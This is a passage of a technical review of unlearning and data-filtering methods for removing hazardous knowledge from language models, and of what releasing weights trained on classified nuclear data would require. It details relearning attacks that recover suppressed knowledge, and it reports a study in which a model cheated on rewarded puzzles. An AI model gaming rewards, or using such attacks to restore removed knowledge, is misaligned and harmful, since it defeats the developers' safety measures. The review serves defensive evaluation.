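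Larger models would take more compute to attack, though perhaps not relative to the compute used to train them. Between the smallest and largest DETER models, the number of fine-tuning tokens needed rose about fivefold while pretraining tokens rose ninefold, so the attack shrank from about 0.017% of pretraining to 0.010%. The gentler setting of $c$ in the largest model may explain part of this drop. If the attack still took 0.010% of pretraining for a model a hundred times larger, trained on a hundred times as much text, it would need about 64 hours on one H100, but nobody has tested DETER at that size.

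### Why the two results on filtering differ

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering withstood 305 million tokens of fine-tuning, while in Glarou and Jaggi's tests 100,000 tokens undid it. The figures differ by a factor of about 3,000, but the two teams measured different things.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
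| Pretraining data | 550 billion tokens | About 20 billion tokens |
| Knowledge filtered out | Biology related to biological weapons | Medicine |
| Measure of recovery | Accuracy on benchmark questions | Loss on medical text |
| Baseline to reach | The unfiltered model's accuracy | The unfiltered model's loss |

The measure of recovery probably matters most. Text loss reflects how well a model predicts every word of a medical paper, and many of those words depend more on the style of such papers than on particular facts. A model can pick up the vocabulary and usual phrasing from a few dozen passages. Also, before the attack, the filtered model's loss on PubMed text was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's, which means that it gave the correct next token about 19% less probability on average. The attack closed that gap in two or three training steps.

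Glarou and Jaggi also measured how much probability the models gave to correct answers on medical exams and similar questions. The next table shows the loss on these answers for models with 521 million parameters, compared with the unfiltered model. The last column was measured when each model's PubMed loss matched the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens | Loss on medical answers before attack | At matching PubMed loss |
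| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.12 million | +1.37 | +1.54 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.16 million | +5.35 | +1.63 |
| Token filtering | 0.18 million | +2.64 | +2.34 |
| DETER | 1.58 million | +5.33 | +2.32 |

Fine-tuning completely undid document filtering as measured by text loss, yet the model was no better at medical questions than before. A gap of 1.54 means that it gave each token of a correct answer only about a fifth of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The two smaller models show the same pattern. Fine-tuning on papers may have made the models slightly worse at answering questions of any kind, since their loss on general questions also rose. This could have hidden a small gain in medical knowledge, but not a full recovery.

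So 0.10 million tokens can teach a filtered model to predict medical papers, but are far from enough to teach it medicine. This is consistent with the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who tested specific facts. An attacker therefore also gains less from the 23-second attack on DETER than it seems. The 521-million-parameter DETER model was still well behind at answering medical questions after its text loss had recovered. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest models to 0.08% of pretraining, and DETER still did worse on medical questions than document filtering alone, though by then it was level with token filtering.

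The RMU row shows the difference between hidden and missing knowledge unusually clearly. RMU raised the loss on medical answers far above that of the filtered model, but brief fine-tuning removed nearly all of that extra loss and left the part due to filtering in place.

Other differences between the studies may also contribute. Model size alone is an unlikely explanation, because a larger model trained on more text knows more general biology, which should make new facts easier to learn. Glarou and Jaggi also tuned their attacks more carefully. Neither team ran the other's test on its own models, so nobody knows how much each difference contributes.

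### Relearning and learning for the first time

If a fact appears nowhere in a model's training data and nothing there implies it, the weights can't depend on it. A perfectly filtered model therefore needs no unlearning to meet Deeb and Roger's strict standard for removal. If an attacker fine-tunes it and gets the right answer, the attacker must have taught it something new.

Someone with the right documents can teach their contents to a filtered model, just as they could to any other open-weight model of similar ability. No defence can rule this out in a model that can still learn. Removing knowledge, however thoroughly, can't make a model more resistant to learning it than a model that never had it. DETER and TAR instead aim to make a model learn the subject more slowly than a model without that knowledge would.

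Filtering therefore protects best when the attacker lacks the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run several thousand more at little extra cost, so they expect getting good data to be the main obstacle. This obstacle is modest for published virology but much bigger for a well-kept secret, since an attacker who had the documents would already have the secret.

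Real filters fall short of this ideal because they miss some documents and because a model may be able to infer a missing fact from others. Casper and colleagues describe evidence that language models can combine information scattered across their training data into general knowledge that no single document states. It is still unknown whether a model can gain a dangerous ability in practice by combining harmless documents.

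Filtering can't remove knowledge that a model has already learned. Its developer would have to retrain it from scratch without that material, and a single training run in *Deep Ignorance* took about 15,600 H100 hours. If the model was meant to learn from classified records, a filtered version wouldn't do the same job. Good results for filtered models also aren't evidence that anyone can remove the knowledge from the original model.

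## Distillation and removable parameters

Filtering works because it keeps hazardous text out of the training data. Two other approaches train on that text and then discard the weights trained on it. In distillation, a developer applies unlearning to a trained model and then trains a new network to copy its outputs. In confinement, the developer steers whatever the model learns from hazardous text into a small set of parameters and deletes them after training. A developer can start distillation from a finished model but has to plan confinement before training begins.

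### Why identical outputs are not enough

Developers often use distillation to make smaller and cheaper models. The new network, called the student, learns to reproduce the probabilities that an existing model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_v p_{teacher}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{teacher}(v)}{p_{student}(v)}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities.

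In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first tested whether training a model to produce perfect outputs would make unlearning last. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and an "oracle" of the same size on the English text alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost exactly in both languages, and trained a randomly initialised student to match the oracle in the same way.

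The attack fine-tuned the models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates. Even at the attacker's best rate, the fresh student relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model relearned it much faster, although all three had behaved almost identically before the attack. The team got the same result with a 300-million-parameter model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

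The toy model of ten facts behind a suppressor suggests why the starting point matters. When the facts are hidden, their strengths are 5, the suppressor is 5 and every score is 0. A new student starts with its strengths and suppressor at 0, so its scores already match, and it cannot learn from the teacher's scores that the teacher's strengths are 5. The bilingual model already has the strengths, and it can match the oracle most easily by raising its suppressor.

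More generally, a fresh student's weights depend only on their random starting values, the text used for distillation and the teacher's outputs on that text. For a fact with answer $Y$, this gives

$$I(\theta_{student}, Y) \leq I\big((\text{text}, \text{outputs}), Y\big)$$

If the text and the teacher's outputs together contain no information about the answer, the student meets Deeb and Roger's strict standard for removal, no matter how much hidden knowledge the teacher retains.

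### Distilling an unlearned model

Making an oracle requires retraining on filtered data, so Lee and colleagues instead used teacher models that had been unlearned with gradient difference, RMU, or a method that spreads the model's probabilities evenly on hazardous text. They distilled each teacher into a fresh network of the same size, using the original training text, including the Korean text. The students resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and some were nearly as resistant as the oracle.

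The RMU student did worst on arithmetic. Its teacher got only 62% of additions and subtractions right and still solved 6.8% of multiplications and divisions, while the even-spread teacher scored 80% and 1.3%. *DUET* (2026), which presents another distillation method, reports a similar problem with a teacher unlearned by gradient ascent. That teacher had lost much of its general ability, and its student unlearned poorly and had less general knowledge.

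A fresh student also needs as many training steps as the original model did. To reduce this cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{start} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{unlearned} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights like those of a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, an old weight of 0.50 and a random weight of 0.30 give a starting value of $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.06 \times 0.30 = 0.218$. The undamaged unlearned model acts as the teacher until the student regains 95% of its performance on the retained material, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

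More damage made the model more resistant to relearning, but the model then took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute. It also required labeling only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it. After 500 steps of relearning, UNDO remained more resistant than SAM and RepNoise, two of the earlier methods.

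### Weaker results on hazardous knowledge

UNDO performed much worse on WMDP, where the team used Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the setting that had worked on languages and arithmetic, distillation failed to repair the model, leaving its MMLU accuracy at 25%, no better than guessing, compared with 55% originally. The team settled for $\alpha = 0.25$, which left MMLU accuracy at 49%.

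UNDO still slowed relearning on both the biology and cyber questions. The attacks varied the text, its format and the learning rate. Some also damaged the weights slightly before fine-tuning, which worked especially well against RepNoise. But UNDO balanced resistance and general ability only about as well as the methods it had beaten on the simpler tasks.

Lee and colleagues blame too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's pretraining. In the smaller experiments, repairs at $\alpha = 0.6$ had taken 20% to 35% of the pretraining text, which for Gemma would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. Their runs took about seven hours on one Nvidia H200 processor, so a full repair at that speed would take roughly 9,000 to 16,000 processor-hours. The explanation is plausible but untested, and a large developer could afford the experiment.

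### What the student could inherit

The argument that a fresh student can't inherit hidden knowledge doesn't apply to UNDO, because its student starts from the old weights. In the WMDP experiments $\beta$ was 0, so the "damage" step only multiplied every weight by 0.75. Before distillation, anyone could reverse this exactly by dividing by 0.75, so any lasting removal had to come from the short distillation that followed.

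A fresh student can learn whatever the teacher's outputs express. The distillation text is far more varied than any forget set, and wherever the unlearning failed to generalise, the teacher will still predict hazardous text well and the student will learn to do the same. The text itself could also have influenced the students' weights a little, because in these experiments they were given Korean text while learning to copy the teacher's predictions.

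A teacher can also pass on a fact by giving the correct answer an unusually low probability. If it gives 1948 a probability of 1% as the founding year of the World Health Organization and gives three wrong years 33% each, a student that copies those probabilities has learned the answer. Gradient difference could produce teachers like this because it trains them to make the correct token unlikely.

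On Korean text, the even-spread teacher's loss was 12.4, close to the loss of about 12.5 that would come from spreading probability evenly over Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. The gradient-difference teacher's loss was 35.1. This higher loss might only mean that the teacher predicted the same nonsense after any Korean text, which would reveal little. Still, a developer who wants to leak as little as possible should prefer the even-spread teacher.

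No outside team appears to have published an attack on UNDO. Glarou and Jaggi cite it but did not test it. UNDO's strongest results come from unlearning a language and arithmetic skills in models of at most 300 million parameters. Those are broad abilities, and specific secrets might behave differently.

### Sending knowledge to parameters that will be deleted

Deleting the weights that store hazardous knowledge is hard because no one knows which weights those are. Models pruned after training to remove a concept have relearned it quickly, perhaps because it is hard to find all the right weights. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) instead chose where the knowledge would be stored before the model learned it. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined this idea into selective gradient masking (SGTM) in *Beyond Data Filtering*.

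SGTM reserves part of every layer for the unwanted subject. In the main experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 neurons. The reserved weights are $\theta_{forget}$ and the others are $\theta_{retain}$. The developer sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

| Training text | Weights used to make the prediction | Weights that change |
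| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only $\theta_{forget}$ |
| Labelled as harmless | Only $\theta_{retain}$ | Only $\theta_{retain}$ |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Take a training step on a passage labelled as biology, in a model that should not know biology. The model predicts each next token using all its weights, and the training software computes the loss and the gradient for every weight. Before the optimiser acts, the software replaces the gradient for $\theta_{retain}$ with zeros:

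$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \;\rightarrow\; \left(\nabla_{\theta_{forget}}\mathcal{L},\; 0\right)$$

Training on a passage labelled as hazardous changes only the reserved weights, $\theta_{forget}$. On passages labelled as harmless, the software switches these weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets $\theta_{forget}$ to zero.

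Cloud and colleagues' version blocks gradients at the activations of a few chosen layers. Shilov and colleagues found that this disrupts training because it also changes the gradients of weights in earlier layers. They also found that the unwanted text can still update some weights the developer will keep.

### What happens to mislabelled text

With filtering, the model learns from a hazardous document that the filter misses just as it would from any other. Confinement could limit the damage through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved weights can predict hazardous text, they also help predict unlabelled passages on the same subject, which leaves less for the other weights to learn.

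A model with two weights illustrates this. Let its prediction be $r + f$, where the correct value is 1, both weights start at 0 and the developer will later delete $f$. Labelled passages change only $f$, while unlabelled ones change both weights equally. If a fraction $u$ of the relevant passages is unlabelled and training takes small steps, $r$ moves $u$ times as far as $f$, so training ends with

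$$r = \frac{u}{1+u}, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+u}$$

With 20% unlabelled, $r$ ends at one sixth, and that part remains after the deletion. Under filtering, the same unlabelled passages would eventually push $r$ to 1, because there would be no $f$ to contribute the rest.

Cloud and colleagues tested absorption with a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They tried to remove what the model learned from stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When the labels were incomplete, gradient routing beat filtering even after fine-tuning on 64 of those stories, though the model also did worse on other stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most robust method. Gradient routing resisted relearning no better than RMU after a correction for the general damage it did to the model.

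Shilov and colleagues measured leakage by estimating how much unwanted text an ordinary model would need to match the SGTM model's performance on the subject after deletion. They trained models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In a 64-million-parameter model, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens had the effect of 965,000 tokens in ordinary training, a leakage of about 0.7%. SGTM's leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition.

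These figures may be too favourable. The team measured the loss on Spanish right after deletion, without an attack, so the test could miss knowledge hidden in the remaining weights. They also didn't correct for the rise in loss caused by the deletion itself, as they did elsewhere in the study. A model can probably separate Spanish from English more easily than hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

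### Relearning after deletion

For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then attacked the model by fine-tuning all its weights on an equal mix of biology and other text until its loss on biology matched that of an ordinary model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
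| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. An attacker therefore needed about two thirds as much biology text as the ordinary model was trained on, which looks more like teaching the model biology than recovering knowledge it still had.

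Part of SGTM's resistance came from its slightly weaker general ability. It took about as long to relearn biology as a less-trained version of the biology-filtered model with similar general ability. SGTM's loss on biology also fell faster at first, and Shilov and colleagues infer that deletion may have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

The token counts may also reflect the attack more than the defence. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model of similar size, 224 million parameters, needed only 0.12 million tokens to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. The two tests used different subjects and texts, but Glarou and Jaggi's attacker also used whichever learning rate worked fastest. SGTM matched filtering in a test where filtering resisted relearning for unusually long, and might not match it against a better-tuned attack.

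Cloud and colleagues earlier tried gradient routing on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, directing the training updates from 20 words and word fragments related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to a small set of neurons. They deleted these neurons, repaired the model by training it on ordinary text, and then fine-tuned it on two documents from WMDP's biology forget set. Its loss on other documents from that set was still 0.18 above the original model's, compared with 0.03 on general text. The 0.18 gap means the model gave the correct next token only about 17% less probability on average, though Cloud and colleagues call the result striking. Fine-tuning on two documents is also a very weak attack.

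### Shared weights and outside tests

In SGTM, the unwanted text can still affect a few weights that survive deletion. These include the normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and, in the Spanish experiment, the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers. When Shilov and colleagues let biology text update more of the surviving weights, the trade-off between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge worsened.

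Strict separation is a drawback for a developer who wants one training run to produce both a model with hazardous knowledge for trusted users and a safe one for everyone else. Before deletion, the standard SGTM model had learned only as much biology as an ordinary model would with 15% of the computing power. Reserving more neurons and loosening the separation raised this to 70%. After deletion, however, the looser version retained as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 12% of the computing power, compared with about 1% for standard SGTM and 5% for filtering.

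Shilov and colleagues also tested the 2024 version of gradient routing on Wikipedia. By the end of training, its losses were similar to those the biology-filtered model had reached only a fifth of the way through. This retest is useful but not independent. No outside team appears to have attacked either method, and Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small for meaningful WMDP scores.

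Work on larger models has so far dealt with behaviour. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) added two sets of neurons, one of them removable, to frozen pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters. They trained one of these models, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for solving arithmetic puzzles. When a monitor detected cheating, training on that attempt updated only the removable set. The model cheated in up to 38% of attempts with both sets active, but almost never after the team deleted the removable set.

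This is good evidence that confinement can work in models of practical size, but it doesn't show that the confined material stays removed under a relearning attack. Because the pretrained weights stay frozen, the method also can't remove anything learned in pretraining. It would suit a developer who adds sensitive material after pretraining and can label all of it. Any sensitive document left unlabeled would train both sets of neurons, and the developer would delete only one set.

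## What releasing nuclear-trained weights would require

US weapons laboratories have begun training language models on data they can't publish. Nobody involved has described a plan to release these models, but the projects show how nuclear secrets could end up in a model's weights.

### Training on secret data

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, oversees three weapons laboratories: Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. According to Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), the labs spent a year building a prototype of a shared model, which they named Chandler. The labs can't easily share their data, so they used federated learning. Each lab trains a copy of the model on its own data, software averages the copies' weights, and every lab starts the next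 round from the average. If the three copies count equally, a round ends with

$$\theta_{new} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\theta_{Sandia} + \theta_{Los\,Alamos} + \theta_{Livermore}\right)$$

After the first round, every copy contains something learned from each lab's data. No lab can simply remove its own contribution later, because the following rounds build on it.

*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists two kinds of data used in the project: about 2 billion tokens of public scientific papers, and "actual data from three labs", including about 150 million tokens in Sandia's initial set. The published speed tests used the public papers. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labs then moved the system to classified machines and trained models on "proprietary data" from all three sites.

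They don't state whether this data included Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets, but they note in their appendix that nobody outside NNSA facilities can reproduce "the classified portion" of the work. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that funds the project, told Sandia Lab News that the agency needs to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets". Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* gives the purpose as "ND applications", which presumably means nuclear deterrence. A model trained on classified data therefore probably exists, but whether it has learned anything about weapons design is less certain.

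In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing a similar plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images. The report's examples of classified material were surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not weapons designs.

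The Genesis Mission, a White House initiative led by the Department of Energy, is connecting the weapons laboratories' supercomputers and equipping them with AI. The NNSA's administrator says in War on the Rocks that it uses the government's "unique classified datasets", partly to improve warhead designs. The article's main example is Aires Tide, a flight-test vehicle that a commercial AI model helped to design. A company team spent most of a year installing the model on an isolated computer at Los Alamos, and engineers then gave the model the vehicle's specifications. The article doesn't mention training on secrets. Putting secrets in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so this kind of use leaves nothing to unlearn.

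### The legal test

Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. The rules for declassifying it are in 10 CFR Part 1045, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018). A senior Energy Department official must decide that the information can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The official considers how widely known the information is, and whether publishing it would significantly help an adversary to develop or improve a nuclear weapon, help terrorists, or harm US foreign relations. The official also weighs benefits such as public education and economic growth. The Defense Department must also agree to declassify information that is mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons.

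That test applies to the facts themselves. A developer who unlearns them wants to release the model while keeping the facts secret, which requires a different decision. Under the same rules, officials can declassify "matter", meaning information in any physical or electronic form, once it "no longer contains or reveals classified information". That definition is broad enough to cover a file of weights, though there seems to be no public case of anyone applying the rule to a neural network. The rule makes no exception for small amounts, so if one secret survives in the weights, officials would have to declassify that secret or keep the model classified.

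The regulation also defines information as facts, data or knowledge, not the medium that holds them. The Sandia team hopes for a model that will not memorise or replicate the labs' data "but still understand it". Such a model would be less likely to reproduce documents, but if it had learned a secret design, it would still contain classified information.

Reviewers normally prepare a classified document for release by removing the sensitive passages, but a model's weights have no passages to remove. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if their selection or completeness adds enough value. Deleting every secret might therefore not be enough if the model can still combine the remaining facts in a revealing way.

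### Who the attacker would be

The criteria refer to adversaries who want to "develop or improve" a nuclear weapon capability. Those who want to improve one already have weapons designers and supercomputers. One of the heaviest published relearning attacks is O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens, which takes about

$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3.05 \times 10^8) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}$$

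operations. El Capitan, Livermore's largest computer, has a benchmark speed of $1.809 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second, according to Kotevska and colleagues. At that speed it could run the attack in seven seconds. If a rival state had a comparable machine and real training ran at a tenth of the benchmark speed, the state could still repeat the attack about 37,000 times in a month.

The attacker would probably know how the unlearning worked, since researchers publish their methods and even a secret method could leak. It might also have some of the nuclear secrets already, from its own weapons research or from espionage. Under eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, a leak doesn't automatically declassify information, so facts the attacker already has can still be Restricted Data. The attacker could fine-tune the released model on those facts to bring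 back others.

A weapons programme can also check what it recovers. Suppose a secret dimension could plausibly have any of 1,000 values, and an attack narrows them to ten without showing which is right. The attack has extracted $\log_2(1{,}000/10) \approx 6.6$ bits out of about 10. Most benchmarks would mark the model's answer wrong nine times out of ten, but designers who can run ten simulations might find the ten candidates very useful.

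A state that downloads the weights can also keep its copy until someone invents a better attack, and the US government can't recall that copy. Nearly all the attacks on unlearned language models covered so far date from 2024 or later. The secrets may need protection for decades, because the regulation presumes that detailed weapon designs are Restricted Data even after the weapon has been retired.

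The hardest requirement follows from the rule that released matter must contain no secrets at all. Suppose a model was trained on 10,000 secrets, and the best attack recovers each one independently with a probability $q$. The chance that the attacker recovers at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^{10{,}000}$$

With $q = 0.1\%$, the attacker recovers about ten secrets on average and is almost certain to recover at least one. To keep $P$ below 5%, the developer would need to reduce $q$ to about five in a million. Real facts aren't independent, and relearning attacks tend to recover them in groups, so complete failure and complete success are both more likely than this formula implies.

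### What published tests measure

Published tests use much weaker attackers and look for something different:

| | Release of nuclear-trained weights | Published tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | A state weapons programme | The developers, or researchers at universities and companies |
| Effort | National supercomputers and years of work | Outside testers have confirmed resistance to a few hundred fine-tuning steps for tamper-resistant methods, and the developers of filtered models tested about 10,000 |
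| Material in hand | Possibly some of the real secrets | Public text, retained text, or part or all of the forget set |
| Subject | Nuclear weapons | Mainly stand-ins for biological, chemical and cyber knowledge, medicine, and invented facts |
| What counts as failure | Recovery of any one secret | Usually a rise in average accuracy |

Even tests that report the worst attack average the score over all the questions, which can hide a few surviving facts. A model that knew the answers to 20 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions and guessed the rest would be expected to score 26.2%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the test couldn't distinguish this model from one that knew nothing and scored 25%. Leaving only 20 of 1,273 facts would be an excellent result for virology in a general-purpose model, but if the facts were nuclear secrets, each one would be a reason to keep the model classified.

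### A test to match

Retraining on T (RTT) suits this attacker well, because it tests whether someone who has some of the unlearned facts can use them to recover the rest. A version for nuclear data could work as follows:

1. Weapons scientists write a question for every secret in the training data, with a short written answer and no options to choose from. They sort the questions into groups so that nobody could work out the answers in one group from those in the others.
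2. The developer unlearns all the groups and gives the weights, the code and a full description of the method to a team with security clearances that had no part in the defence.
3. The team trains on all the groups except one and tries to recover that one by any means it likes, including fine-tuning, prompts and direct changes to the weights. It repeats this until it has held out each group once.
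4. The team runs the same attacks on a control model that never learned the secrets.
5. The evaluators pool the results of all the attacks, because a state could do the same.

If $R_a(\theta)$ is the set of secrets that attack $a$ recovers from a model with weights $\theta$, the result is

$$\text{Leak} = \bigcup_a R_a(\theta_{unlearned}) \setminus \bigcup_a R_a(\theta_{control})$$

which is the set of secrets that some attack recovered from the unlearned model and none recovered from the control. The developer needs this set to be empty.

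Testing every secret is expensive, but a sample wouldn't be enough. If the team tested 1,000 of 10,000 secrets and recovered none, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which would leave up to 30 recoverable secrets.

Lucky guesses complicate the scoring. If each secret has 1,000 plausible values and the team gets ten guesses per secret, it will get about 1% of the secrets right even if the model retains none of them. Over 10,000 secrets, that is about 100 false alarms. Evaluators could count a secret only if the team recovers it in several separate runs, but this would miss a secret that the model outputs only occasionally, which a patient state could still find and check.

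Sorting the facts into independent groups would be harder for nuclear weapons than for historical dates, since physics connects the parts of a design. The control model helps identify these connections. If it correctly answers a held-out question after the same training, the answer probably followed from the other secrets and public science. That wouldn't be a failure of unlearning, though officials might still object to releasing a model that can make the inference.

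Preserving the knowledge a model should keep is also harder in physics. Part 1045 presumes that the properties of plutonium at ordinary temperature and pressure are unclassified, but that material properties under the conditions of a nuclear explosion are Restricted Data if they are mainly useful for weapons work. The forget set and the retain set would both contain facts about plutonium, so a method that suppresses the whole subject would damage the model's knowledge of ordinary science.

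Secrecy would weaken the test too. Qi and colleagues found TAR's weaknesses because they could download its weights and attack them without anyone's permission. Only people the government had cleared and chosen could take part in a classified test. Anyone with access to Restricted Data must avoid confirming secrets that have become public, so the team could publish little about which attacks worked and on what.

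### Made-up secrets

A project on a different safeguard suggests how to bring in outsiders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the NNSA on a classifier that distinguishes worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. They had to do this without the NNSA revealing classified information or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations.

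NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic built the classifier from the list and generated hundreds of synthetic prompts, some worrying and some harmless. NNSA staff checked the classifier's scores against the expected labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the process. In the preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

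These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were worrying, since $(1-0.962)/(1-0.948) \approx 0.73$, whereas in real use conversations about nuclear weapons of any kind are rare. The classifier flagged no harmless prompts in the test, but when Anthropic ran it on real traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A further step that reviewed flagged conversations together identified these as harmless. Synthetic prompts were therefore good enough to build and check the classifier, but they were easier to classify than real conversations.

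Researchers could test unlearning in a similar way with made-up secrets. They would write documents about a fictional weapons programme, including invented designs and measurements, and NNSA staff would check that the numbers would not help anyone infer real ones. The researchers would mix the documents into a model's pretraining data about as often as the real secrets occur in the classified model's data, apply the same unlearning method, and publish the weights for anyone to attack. A second model, pretrained without the documents, would be the control. The documents should go into pretraining because Deeb and Roger's results on random birthdays suggest that facts added by fine-tuning can be easier to remove.

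If outsiders recovered the made-up secrets, they would show that the method had failed, without exposing anything real. If they didn't, the cleared team would still have to test the actual model, because invented measurements may not fit together as real ones do. Attacks that exploit the physics linking real secrets might therefore not work on the invented ones.

### Added risk and the presence of secrets

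OpenAI ran a worst-case test before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and trained the model on hacking exercises for cybersecurity. The resulting models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open-weight models could do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

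The study tested a serious attack, in which the developer itself tried to make the model dangerous. But it measured how much risk the release would add when other capable models were already available. The source of the fine-tuned model's abilities didn't matter, so the team could teach it new material and let it look things up.

Before a nuclear release, an agency has to answer the narrower question of whether the weights contain particular facts. A model could do badly at every long technical task in a study like OpenAI's and still recite a classified measurement. A model with no secrets could meet the "no longer contains or reveals" standard, yet might be so good at physics that releasing it would be unwise. Comparing the model with existing open models doesn't help much, because those models presumably don't contain the secrets. The agency would need to test both for secrets and for what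 the model can do.

### Secrets from fine-tuning and from pretraining

If a developer fine-tunes an existing model on secrets, the safest course is to keep the fine-tuned model classified and release the original weights. According to Carlson, the three laboratories started from Meta's Llama 3 models and later added Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, so the original weights are already public. The Pentagon's plan also starts from a copy of an existing model, and the company would still have the original.

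The labs might want to share what a model learned from unclassified material during the same training. They could repeat the training with only that material, which takes little compute at this scale. Two passes over the 2 billion tokens of scientific papers took 45 hours on a single system for the 8-billion-parameter model. The labs would then have a version that was never trained on the classified material, so they would have no reason to rely on unlearning.

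Weights count as clean only if they were saved before the model trained on any classified document and before they were averaged with another lab's copy that had been trained on classified data. Later training must also avoid text or scores produced by such a model. Carlson reports that the project got better results from reinforcement learning in which another language model scores the answers. If that second model had learned classified information, its scores could transfer some of it to the model being trained.

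Even a public model may have learned Restricted Data from leaks, since the regulation warns that the open literature can contain information that is still classified. Releasing the same weights again would reveal nothing new, but officials couldn't confirm which of the model's statements were true.

If the pretraining data included classified text from the start, the only clean version of the model is its random initial weights. None of the published accounts describes a language model pretrained from scratch on Restricted Data, so this case may still be hypothetical. If the classified text was added halfway through, the developer could return to the last weights saved before then and pay to repeat the rest of the training without that text. A laboratory that might later want to release a model can avoid both problems by leaving all classified text until the end of training and saving the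 weights just before adding it.

Otherwise, the developer has to choose between unlearning and retraining from scratch without the secrets. Unlearning would have to pass the test described above, which needs a control model that never learned the secrets. In this case, the developer would have to pretrain that control, and could then release it instead of the unlearned model.
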